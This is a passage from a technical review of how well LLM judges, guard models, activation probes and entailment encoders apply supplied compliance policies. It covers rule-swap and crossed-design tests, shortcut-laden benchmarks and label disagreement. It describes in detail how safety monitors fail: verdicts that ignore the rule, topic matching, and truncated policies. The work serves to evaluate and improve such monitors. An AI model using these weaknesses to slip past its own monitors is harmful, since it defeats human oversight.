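An average can hide a minority of cases in which the judge does depend on the rule. To find them, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases that each model judged correctly with the rule but incorrectly without it. They found 94 to 187 such cases for each LLM and 49 for Llama Guard. Swapping the rule in these cases changed 73% to 78% of the LLMs' verdicts and all of Llama Guard's.

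This suggests that the models use the rule when the story doesn't settle the matter, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages imply. The researchers chose these cases because one change to the rule had already altered the verdict, so a second change was likely to alter it too. Given how often each LLM answered "compliant" in the subset, unrelated verdicts would have differed 67% to 72% of the time. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its expected rate, with 78% against 67%. Llama Guard's expected rate was 100%, because it returned to its usual answer once it lost the correct rule.

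Two other results support this. Reversing the rule changed only 33% to 52% of the LLMs' verdicts in the subset, although this rests on 31 to 53 cases per model. Only six cases belonged to the subsets of all four LLMs. We would expect more overlap if these cases truly depended on the rule. Many were probably borderline for a particular model.

Deletion also corrected some verdicts. It changed about 240 of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts, 187 of them from right to wrong. It changed about 205 of Qwen's, more than half of them from wrong to right.

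#### Higher sensitivity on contracts

In the same test on ContractNLI, Koreeda and Manning's set of non-disclosure agreements, a hypothesis replaced the rule and a contract excerpt replaced the story. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model tested, changed 31.8% of its verdicts, about four times the rate on OmniCompliance, and was right 78.6% of the time. The test excluded neutral pairs, so every excerpt either supported or contradicted its hypothesis.

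This test is the closest of these to what an entailment model does. A contract excerpt doesn't sound compliant or non-compliant by itself, so the judge needs the statement being checked to reach a verdict. On a sample from LegalBench, sensitivity was also fairly high, at 25.5%, but accuracy was 49.7%, so many of the changed verdicts may have been guesses. Rule sensitivity evidently depends on the cases as much as on the judge, so an operator can't apply a figure from one dataset to another.

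### Reversing the criteria for a chatbot's answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses material closer to AI policy. It draws on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria, such as naming a suitable class of drug and a correct starting dose. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether a chatbot's answer met one criterion. Another model, Mistral-7B, then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewritten pairs by hand.

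When a criterion was replaced with its opposite, the judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with Llama's. Even a perfect judge would reverse somewhat less than 100% of its verdicts, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that mentions no drug fails a criterion that requires the correct dose, and it could also fail one that requires an incorrect dose. Such answers are unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

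Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it, and the judge told them apart as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge is a small model from 2024, and some of Mistral's answers may not have met or broken the criterion as intended. But if the judge also often misses a reversed answer, its trouble with reversed criteria is probably part of a general weakness rather than a problem specific to the rule.

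In a third experiment, classifiers that received only the criterion predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. This resembles the hypothesis-only baseline for entailment models. The result doesn't prove that the judge relied on the criterion's wording, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier could learn which ones.

### What remains when the rule is gone

An earlier study from the group behind the 20-domain test looked inside the models. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), the main judge is an activation probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that a language model computes while reading a text. To build one, the researchers averaged those numbers, called activations, over some compliant examples and over some violations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d. The score of a new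 case with activations a is

score = a · d

A higher score means the case more closely resembles the compliant examples. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text. The table shows the results of changing the input.

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and story | 0.952 |
| Story only | 0.955 |
| Story with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule only | 0.563 |

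Deleting the rule improved the score slightly, by 0.003. On four larger models, the change was also tiny, between −0.0015 and −0.0035.

However, Sadhu and colleagues built a new probe for each kind of input, so the result shows that a probe can learn to separate these cases without any rules, not that a finished judge would ignore a rule it had been given. A classifier that only counts words also did better without the rule (0.931 against 0.896), and the same study found that word counts alone predict the labels in several other compliance datasets.

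The next test paired each of 208 real scenarios with one rule that permitted the behavior and one that prohibited it, so the correct verdict depended on the rule. The original probe scored 0.502, which is chance level. It also scored 0.500 on pairs from *SafePyramid* in which the conversation is identical and only a change in policy changes the correct verdict. The best new probe trained on the 208 pairs scored 0.943.

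Those probes may have succeeded only by learning to match permissive rules with "compliant" and prohibitive ones with "violation", without checking the scenario. LLM judges also varied widely on these pairs. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the two versions correctly in 86.5% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 23% and 46% under the same instructions. Because a judge can do well on this test from the rule's tone alone, neither high nor low scores are a good measure of whether it applies the rule.

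### The crossed design

Sadhu and colleagues removed this shortcut by pairing each of two rules with each of two cases. To illustrate, suppose one rule requires a company to keep customer data for at most 90 days, and the other for at least 90 days. In one case the company deleted the data after 400 days, and in the other after 30.

| | Deleted after 400 days | Deleted after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
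| Keep for at most 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule appears once with a violation and once with a compliant case, so a judge given only the rule would be right half the time. A judge given only the case would also be right half the time, because keeping data for 400 days violates one row's rule and complies with the other's.

Scoring the rule and the case separately and adding the scores doesn't help either. Suppose a judge gives two rules suspicion scores r₁ and r₂ and two cases scores c₁ and c₂, and each case violates only the rule with the same number. The violations then score r₁ + c₁ and r₂ + c₂, and the compliant pairings score r₁ + c₂ and r₂ + c₁. Both sets have the same total, so the two violations can't both score higher than the two compliant pairings. The judge has to work out how the rule applies to the case.

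The test set is stricter than the 90-day illustration because the two rules in each group contain nearly the same words. In one example, a bank may run simplified checks on dormant accounts below $1,000 if they are retail and below $5,000 if they are institutional. The second rule swaps these limits. The cases are a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. The set has 200 such groups of four across eight domains, and software computed the labels from the numbers.

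The table gives each judge's AUROC and the share of groups in which it got all four pairings right. Random guessing would get all four right in 1 group out of 16, or 6.25%.

| Judge | Kind | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Simple classifier | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probes on three models | Activation probe | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed set | Activation probe | 0.670 | 11.0% |
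| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | LLM judge | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | LLM judge | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Several judges did worse than random guessing on the last measure. A judge that gives each case the same verdict under both rules always gets two of the four pairings right, so it never gets a whole group right. The two guard models could not avoid this because they work from fixed lists of harms and can't take in a new rule.

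The last two rows give the most informative comparison because the model, rules and cases are the same. Llama was at chance when asked for an immediate verdict, but solved most of the groups when it reasoned step by step first. This second version covered only 40 groups, with one prompt and one run, and 74.4% matches 29 out of 39, so one group seems to be missing from the count. The 95% confidence interval is 59% to 85%. Even the lower end is far above chance, which shows that a fairly small model can solve the test.

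Larger and newer models may be able to make the comparison in one step, but the study didn't run them on the crossed set, so the result doesn't show that every judge needs to reason in writing. A score at chance also doesn't prove that a judge failed to process the rule. The judge could process it and still fail to identify the type of account, find the matching limit or compare the two numbers. It might do better with a rule that involves no arithmetic, such as "Do not recommend a dose". For an operator whose policy is full of limits and exceptions, though, the wrong verdict matters more than its cause.

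### Removing one rule from a policy

A real policy usually contains many rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave judges a list of rules and a text that broke at least one of them, then removed only the rules it broke. If no remaining rule covers the same behavior, the correct verdict becomes "safe" and an unchanged verdict is an error.

In a second test, they kept all the rules and changed only their order, which should never alter a verdict.

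| Judge | Kind | Switched to "safe" without the broken rule | Same verdict after reordering | Accuracy, original order → new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | LLM judge | 64% | 80% | 75.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | LLM judge | 82% | 89% | 77.3% → 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Guard model | 36% | 87% | 81.7% → 74.2% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Guard model | Not tested | 66% | 60.7% → 67.1% |

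DynaGuard did worst at detecting the missing rule, although its developers trained it specifically to enforce rules supplied at run time. When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, all three models in the removal test labeled almost everything safe. DynaGuard seems to need some list of rules to flag a violation, but the list often doesn't have to include the rule that the text breaks.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning probably makes the model look better than it is. Even with the full policy, it missed most violations, with an F1 of 0.27, so it was inclined to answer "safe" anyway. The order test has the opposite weakness, because a judge that ignored the policy would pass it every time. A judge should do well on both tests and be accurate. Reasoning improved Qwen's results on both tests, consistent with the crossed design, but increased the time per example from a quarter of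 a second to nearly ten seconds.

#### A guard that cites the right rule

Li and colleagues built a guard model, LPG, to get the benefit of reasoning with less computation. It replaces written reasoning with ten internal steps, and they trained it on constantly changing lists of rules. Its verdict includes the broken rule's number in the list, as in "unsafe, policy 3", so that people can check the decision.

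Sadhu and colleagues later put LPG through a similar test, using 200 violations from the crossed set. Each came with the rule it broke and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of them as unsafe, and the researchers then changed the list:

- When they removed the broken rule, LPG switched to "safe" in 44.5% of the 182 cases. The figure was the same when they removed every rule.
- When they replaced the broken rule with its counterpart, under which the same behavior complies, LPG switched in only 7.1%, or about 13 cases.
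- When they shuffled the list, 92.5% of verdicts stayed the same.
- When they added more irrelevant rules, LPG wrongly switched to "safe" in 2.7%.

When the broken rule was present, LPG correctly gave that rule's position 91% to 95% of the time. It could find the relevant rule, but its verdict hardly depended on what that rule required. The gap between 44.5% and 7.1% suggests that LPG looks for a rule on the right topic. The replacement rule covers the same subject in almost the same words, so a guard that works this way would still report a violation. Entailment models make a similar mistake when they rely on shared words.

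LPG's AUROC was 0.535 on the whole crossed set, against 0.943 on the ordinary OmniCompliance cases. The crossed set is a hard test for LPG, since Li and colleagues trained it mainly to moderate conversations, not to compare account balances with limits. But an operator who saw the ordinary score and the accurate citations would have had good reason to think LPG was applying the rules. Citations are useful for showing human reviewers where to look, but they are poor evidence that the verdict follows from the cited rule.

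### Judges that follow a change in strictness

Newer LLM judges can be very sensitive to changes in a policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, each judge assessed 200 records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the lenient one used weaker wording, such as "should avoid" instead of "must not", and applied only to clear and significant violations rather than to any violation.

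The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was 59% for the larger GPT-5.6-sol. Of the 516 changes across five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should when a policy becomes more lenient. This pattern strongly suggests that the judges take the policy into account.

Several differences could explain why these figures are so much higher than those on OmniCompliance. The judges are more recent, and the cases are less clear-cut because the researchers deliberately included many that people had labeled differently under strict and lenient standards. The rule change is also easier to follow. A judge told to report only significant violations can comply by reporting fewer violations overall, without connecting a particular rule to a particular action. The crossed design is a harder test because a general shift toward "safe" does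 not improve the score.

The same study shows why a small sensitivity to rule changes is hard to interpret. The researchers also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. To allow for random variation, they ran the same prompt several times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed anyway. After this correction, moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front still changed 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the four smaller judges. For GPT-5.6-sol, the rewrites caused no more changes than repeating the prompt did.

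On OmniCompliance, replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 8% to 12% of verdicts. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that some of those changes may also have been reactions to wording. An operator who measures rule sensitivity should also test harmless rewrites, and look for a judge whose verdicts change often when the rule's meaning changes but rarely when only its wording does.

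### What can be inferred about entailment encoders

These rule-change experiments tested LLM judges, guard models and activation probes, but no entailment encoders. The closest evidence about an encoder comes from tax law. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) simplified parts of the US tax code and wrote two short cases for each provision, one where it applies and one where it doesn't. In one provision, for example, a person legally separated under a decree of divorce does not count as married.

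Holzenberger and colleagues trained BERT on 176 of these cases and tested it on another 100. It scored about the same with and without the statutes, but both scores were close to what it would have gotten by always choosing the most common answer. Because BERT had little accuracy to lose, the comparison can't show whether it ignored the statutes or never learned the task. The statutes' length may have contributed, since the longest section has 1,151 words, well over BERT's input limit. The statutes do contain the answers, since a program the researchers wrote by hand from the same provisions got every case right.

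The framing of the compliance check, then, probably matters a great deal for encoders. When the behavior is the premise, the rule is a short hypothesis. That hypothesis is likely to have some effect on an encoder's verdict, since small changes in hypothesis wording had large effects in Goldzycher and Schneider's hate speech test. An LLM judge's higher sensitivity on ContractNLI, which has a similar format, is consistent with this. The greater risk in this framing is that the encoder's verdict depends on the wrong features of the hypothesis, such as a negation.

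An encoder with ordinary training would probably do worse when the policy is the premise, scoring close to chance on the crossed set, though nobody seems to have checked. The crossed set uses pairs of rules with almost the same words in almost the same order, and BERT did badly on similar pairs in HANS. Writing out intermediate steps raised Llama's score from chance, but an encoder answers in one pass and can't do this.

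An operator can run a small version of the test on any encoder. For the dose rule, the premises could be "Take two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets" and "Please ask a pharmacist which medicine to take". The hypotheses could be "The response recommends a dose" and "The response does not recommend a dose". A sound model should label two of the four pairings as entailment and the other two as contradiction. If it labels both pairings with the "not" hypothesis as contradiction, its verdict depends on the negation instead of the response.

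## Can compliance benchmarks show that a judge understands the policy?

Some compliance benchmarks can, but a high score on most public ones is weak evidence that a judge understands the policy. In August 2026, Sadhu and colleagues audited seven of these benchmarks and concluded that four can't test whether a judge uses the rule. On those four, a classifier that only counts words could predict most labels from either the case or the rule alone. A judge that scores well on them may be applying the policy or relying on the same word patterns. The labels are also less certain than an accuracy figure makes them seem, since people often disagree about what a text entails and whether a response breaks a rule.

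### How a case gives away its label

The easiest way to build a compliance benchmark is to start with the verdicts. A developer can have a language model summarize the events in enforcement decisions, or prompt it to write a story in which a company breaks a certain rule. Either way, the model is given the verdict before it writes the case. Violations may then contain phrases such as "despite repeated warnings", and compliant cases phrases such as "promptly notified". A classifier can learn to predict the verdict from these phrases without seeing any rules, much as hypothesis-only baselines label entailment pairs without the premise.

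Each case in OmniCompliance, the collection of enforcement cases that Sadhu and colleagues used to test rule changes, originally included an outcome field that stated the answer, with text such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations". They deleted the field and rebuilt their activation probe, and its AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952.

Deleting the outcome field didn't help much because the rest of the account contains the same information in different words. Even a measure of sentiment fitted on movie reviews reached 0.914 without the field. Much of the task therefore amounts to telling bad news from good. Fixing this would require rewriting the accounts in neutral language or pairing each one with a second rule that reverses the verdict.

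### The audit of seven benchmarks

The table shows how well word counts predicted the labels. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | Text available to the classifier | AUROC | Can it test rule use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Case only | 0.982 | No |
| AIReg-Bench | Case only | 0.957 | No |
| OmniCompliance | Case only | 0.931 | No |
| SafePyramid | Rule only | Above 0.90 | No |
| CompliBench | Case only | 0.879 | Borderline |
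| FlexBench | Case only | 0.802 | Yes |
| IFEval | Case only | 0.574 | Yes |

SafePyramid failed for a different reason than the other three benchmarks. Predicting the labels from its conversations alone was no better than chance, with a score of exactly 0.500, but some rules were much more likely than others to come with a violation. Part of the benchmark can still be used, because word counts also scored 0.500 on a subset of matched pairs with opposite labels.

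Human experts labeled the 120 documents in AIReg-Bench, but word counts still predicted their labels. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to the documents' style, so careful labeling can't fix cases whose wording reveals the answer. IFEval did best, probably because a program determines its labels by checking whether each response follows the instructions.

CompliBench also has a leak in its metadata. The benchmark creates violations by modifying the instructions for some turns of a conversation, and 823 of the 830 violating turns still have the modified instruction in a metadata field. A classifier given this field scored 0.990.

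A judge can score lower on DynaBench when it receives the policy. LPG, the guard model that cites the rule it applies, scored 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one and 0.913 with none. This is probably because LPG accepts only 1,024 tokens, so the policy displaced part of the transcript, which contained the clues. A developer who tuned a guard to this benchmark could end up removing the policy from its input.

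The audit doesn't prove that any particular judge used these clues. The word-count classifiers were trained on part of each test set and predicted the labels for the rest. When Sadhu and colleagues instead trained the same kind of classifier on DynaBench's official training data, it did little better than chance on the test set. A judge trained on that data might not learn the shortcut either, although a large model could already associate the same wording with violations.

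Deciding which benchmarks are usable is also partly a matter of judgment. Sadhu and colleagues ruled out a benchmark if word counts scored high and their own probe didn't clearly beat them. On OmniCompliance, the probe beat every simple baseline in 11 of 20 domains, one short of their preset target. A score of 0.802 on FlexBench still leaves plenty of room for shortcuts. The audit did not include entailment encoders, but their reliance on cues in SNLI and MNLI suggests that they could learn these shortcuts too.

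### How a score of 99% fell to chance

In *Governed Deduction*, Shu and Lin (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could learn who may run a database query. Each item contained a query, a policy stating what each role may access, and a request to run the query under one role. The items came in 4,461 pairs. Each pair had the same query and policy but two different roles, only one of which the policy allowed to run the query.

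The classifier was right on 99.19% of the test items. Shu and Lin also trained two control classifiers that received only part of the input.

| Input | Original role names | Shuffled role names |
|---|---|---|
| Query, policy and request | 99.19% | 50% |
| Query and policy only | 50% | 50% |
| Request only | 100% | 50% |

The request-only control showed that a classifier could get every item right without the policy, because the permitted role was always called User_1 and the denied role was always User_2, User_3 or User_4. Shu and Lin then shuffled the names separately for each policy, making the same change in the policy and the request, so that User_3 could be permitted under one policy and denied under another. After the shuffle, all three classifiers labeled every test request as permitted, which is right half the time.

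A researcher who ran only the query-and-policy control would have missed the shortcut and thought the dataset was sound, because that control gets identical input for both items in a pair and can never score above 50%. Shu and Lin also ran a program that applies the policy directly. It scored 100% on the shuffled items, so the shuffling hadn't made them unanswerable.

The 99.19% is a reason for caution, because without the controls it would have looked like excellent evidence of rule use. A compliance benchmark could have a similar flaw if, for example, all its violations came from one chatbot with a distinctive style. The fall to 50% is almost no evidence about entailment models or LLM judges. The classifiers add up weights for words and pairs of words, so they have no direct way to check whether the role in the request matches a role in the policy, whereas an encoder can compare the two.

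### When people disagree about the label

Accuracy measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, and a few annotators can easily choose a label that most people would reject. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. To screen out careless workers, they used an initial test and mixed in pairs with known answers.

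In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, and more labels probably wouldn't settle the question.

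The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These pairs were unusually contentious, so the changes are only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets they came from. That is still enough to affect a comparison between two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

Nie and colleagues also tested BERT, RoBERTa and other entailment models on these pairs. Accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. The models' probabilities also poorly matched the split among annotators. On the MultiNLI pairs, no model did better than a baseline that gave each label a probability of one third. So if an entailment model gives a 0.70 probability that a behavior violates the policy, an operator shouldn't assume that 70% of people would call it a violation.

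### How many people is a panel of LLMs worth?

Developers often save money by using LLMs' votes as labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the votes of 32 LLMs with the human labels in ChaosNLI, using 1,000 items from each of its three parts. One part contains pairs from SNLI and another contains pairs from MultiNLI. In the third, annotators choose which of two events better explains a short story.

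Their main measure asks how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the split in human opinion as accurately as the panel does. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the shares of people who choose each label, the expected squared error of m people is

(1 − h₁² − h₂² − h₃²) / m

Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10%. The numerator is 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.54, which is the expected error for one person. Dividing by three gives 0.18 for three people, so a panel with an error of 0.18 is equivalent to three people. Li and colleagues applied this idea to averages over all the items.

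The 32 LLMs were equivalent to 2.3 people on MultiNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on the stories. Adding more LLMs like these would barely help, because the projected limits were 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different panel of 32 LLMs was equivalent to about 1.5 people on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a task closer to judging compliance.

These numbers can make a panel look worse than it is if the goal is to find the majority label. In the example above, a panel that unanimously chose the majority label would have an error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. It would be worth only 0.54 / 0.26, or about 2.1 people, although its answer was right. Li and colleagues also measured the panel's diversity, which was equivalent to that of 4.2 to 6.5 people, and whether the LLMs make mistakes on the same items. By that last measure, the 32 LLMs supplied only about two independent votes. This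 last result is the most worrying for a benchmark because it means a unanimous panel is weak evidence that the label is correct.

LLMs can also agree with each other far more than people do. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 when labeling scientific questions, while human raters reached 0.17. A developer who checked only whether the models agreed would have thought these labels were fairly reliable. Policy questions may be easier to agree on.

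### Do judges agree about published policies?

Raw agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. If two judges each flag 5% of responses at random, they will agree on 90.5% of all responses, but κ will be 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this gap between raw and corrected agreement in practice. Its judges were fairly consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other, especially on criteria such as cultural sensitivity.

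In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three LLM judges the complete OpenAI Model Spec and 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and κ across all three judges was 0.42.

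One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided it. Two models judged the response. o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude passed the answer and o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Each judge was stricter in one case, so an operator couldn't reconcile them by adjusting a threshold.

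The failure rate depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. Among the scenarios on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% if a majority of judges had to flag each response, and in 49.4% if one judge was enough. Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to force conflicts between values, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations.

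Agreement is much higher when the rules are specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge and six annotators checked responses for particular violations listed in a rubric. The κ between the judge and the annotators was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between annotators. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports a κ of 0.86 between GPT-4.1 and human annotators over 24,720 judgments, each about a single specification. The annotators included the researchers, who knew the specifications well, so other people might agree less.

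Vague rules leave more to the judge's interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm", which could cover only physical harm or also harm to feelings and reputation. Courts limit differences in interpretation through precedent and appeals, which AI judges usually lack. A panel of LLM judges became more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the judges how to interpret them.

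### What detailed definitions change

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, with exclusions, decision rules and worked examples. The harassment definition is over 300 lines long. Six LLMs then labeled real ChatGPT conversations twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the long one.

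Disagreement fell most on whether a conversation contained an attempt at harassment. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the short definition and 0.4 with the long one, a 57-fold reduction. Other reductions were much smaller. On hateful content, for example, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

Some of the improvement may come simply from the judges flagging fewer conversations, because the long definitions exclude many borderline cases, such as hostility toward fictional characters. Agreement tends to rise when nearly every answer is "no", and only 16 conversations in one harassment sample met the long definition.

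In another test, three people and three LLMs used the same long definitions to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table shows how often the members of each group disagreed about whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | LLMs, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

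Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the LLMs. They found that people often departed from the text. When a conversation fitted several categories, people tended to choose one, such as financial harm, without checking whether the conversation also met the definition of non-violent crime. People also flagged conversations that merely looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. These findings are plausible, since 300 lines is a lot to remember, but they depend on how the researchers interpreted definitions they had written.

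Small models had a similar problem. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't. Nano often matched harmful keywords and failed to apply the exclusions. An entailment encoder with a 512-token input limit would probably do worse because such a document is far too long for it, but Berlin and Swanda didn't test one.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

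Judges can agree on a bad verdict. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, found an example when they used LLMs to check responses against OpenAI's specification. One rule tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges marked responses that explained how to perform CPR as non-compliant, although CPR could save a life.

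Ahmed and colleagues argue that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording over its spirit, and that the rule needs better wording. The label "non-compliant" is defensible if the benchmark tests enforcement of the text, but poor if it tests enforcement of what OpenAI presumably wanted. Neither more votes from similar LLMs nor a higher κ would settle whether the label is wrong.

The objection is right that consistency isn't enough, but a judge's accuracy on a case means little if careful readers of the same policy can't agree on that case. Berlin and Swanda's solution is to have the policy's owners decide disputed cases and write the decisions into the policy. This seems the best option for a company's own rules, as long as the owners also review some cases everyone agrees on. Otherwise, errors like the one about CPR would go unnoticed.

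### The controls a benchmark needs

To count as evidence of rule use, a judge's score should be well above what a classifier can achieve with part of the input:

gain = score with rule and case − the higher of (score with rule only) and (score with case only)

In Shu and Lin's original data, the score was 99.19% with the rule and 100% without it, a gain of −0.81 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues' probe on OmniCompliance also did slightly better without the rule. Neither system's excellent headline score is evidence that it used the rule.

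A judge could still show a positive gain by adding up separate clues in the rule and the case, so the benchmark also needs a crossed design.

Several other checks would prevent the problems described above:

- Train the partial-input classifiers on the test set itself, using one part to predict the rest. DynaBench's official training data would have missed its shortcut.
- Include names, formatting and metadata in the search for shortcuts, since these gave away the labels in Shu and Lin's data and in CompliBench.
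- After removing a shortcut, confirm that a program or careful readers can still work out the correct labels.
- Collect several labels per case from people who have the full policy, publish how they split, and report accuracy separately for disputed cases.
- Report κ alongside raw agreement, and state whether the labels follow the policy's text or its purpose.
- Keep a fresh test set for the final result. Shu and Lin warn against tuning new models on theirs, because they have already studied its results.

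## How do judges do with long policies, conversations and agents' actions?

Judges are less reliable on long material than on single responses. Entailment models accept only short texts and were trained on even shorter ones. LLM judges can process a whole policy or conversation, but they often match behavior to the wrong rule, and they judge more violations compliant when a rule appears among many others. Even a perfect judge would miss some violations, because the fact that makes an action a violation may be missing from its input.

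### Why length is hard for entailment models

Many entailment encoders accept only 512 tokens. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) used one that, by default, cuts whatever doesn't fit from the end of the text. If a policy is too long and lists its exceptions last, such a model would still return a score without having processed them. Newer encoders accept more. ModernBERT, which *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) used to check numerical claims, takes 8,192 tokens.

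A higher limit doesn't guarantee that the model can use a long premise, because the standard training pairs are short. Premises average 17 tokens in SNLI and 28 in MultiNLI, while the contracts in ContractNLI average more than 2,000. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) found that the performance of a model trained on MultiNLI fell sharply once the premise passed 150 words. Performance fell much less for a model trained on longer reading-comprehension passages that had been converted into entailment pairs.

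Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, got better results from short training pairs by combining five datasets. When the hypothesis was short, their model did well on premises much longer than those in its training data, until they neared its 512-token limit. For longer documents, they split the premise into sentences and scored each one against the hypothesis. They chose entailment or contradiction, whichever had the highest score from any sentence, or neutral if neither score passed 0.5. On documents over the limit, splitting raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.41.

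Much of the remaining difficulty is in finding the right passage. Schuster and colleagues tested the model on contracts without training it on any. Its F1 on entailment and contradiction averaged 0.78 when it was given only the relevant sentences of each contract, and 0.42 when it had to search the whole contract. Some of that gap arises because the first test left out neutral pairs. Joining the highest-scoring sentences and running the model on them again raised the whole-contract average to 0.53.

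Splitting also creates more chances for a false alarm. Contracts in ContractNLI have 79 text spans on average, according to *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026). If a model wrongly finds entailment in 1% of irrelevant spans, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 55% of contracts of that length.

LLMs can take in a whole contract at once, but they still make many errors. In *HARDEN* (2026), LLMs not trained on the task scored 70.5% to 72.9% on ContractNLI's three labels. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement over what counts as neutral.

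### Violations that no single piece contains

Splitting can hide a violation that spans several pieces, such as asking for a phone number twice. Joining the highest-scoring sentences and running the model on them again may not help. Suppose a policy forbids discussing alcohol with children. A user mentions being 15 in the second message and asks for a cocktail recipe in the twelfth, and the chatbot provides one. "I'm 15" has nothing to do with alcohol, so it would probably score as neutral and be left out of the second run.

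Adding nearby sentences doesn't seem to help entailment models much either. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic methods of checking whether a document supports its summary. For each summary sentence, they retrieved similar sentences from the document, along with up to two sentences on either side of each. On summaries of court judgments, the wider context raised the average scores of two entailment-based methods by only 0.01 and 0.03. The average score of AlignScore, which was trained on entailment and other tasks, rose by 0.28.

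Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. But the two entailment methods also gave lower scores to general statements whose meaning overlapped with many parts of a judgment. This fits the view that the methods depend on finding support in one place, which would make them worse at judging rules about a pattern across a conversation.

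### CompliBench: finding violations in conversations

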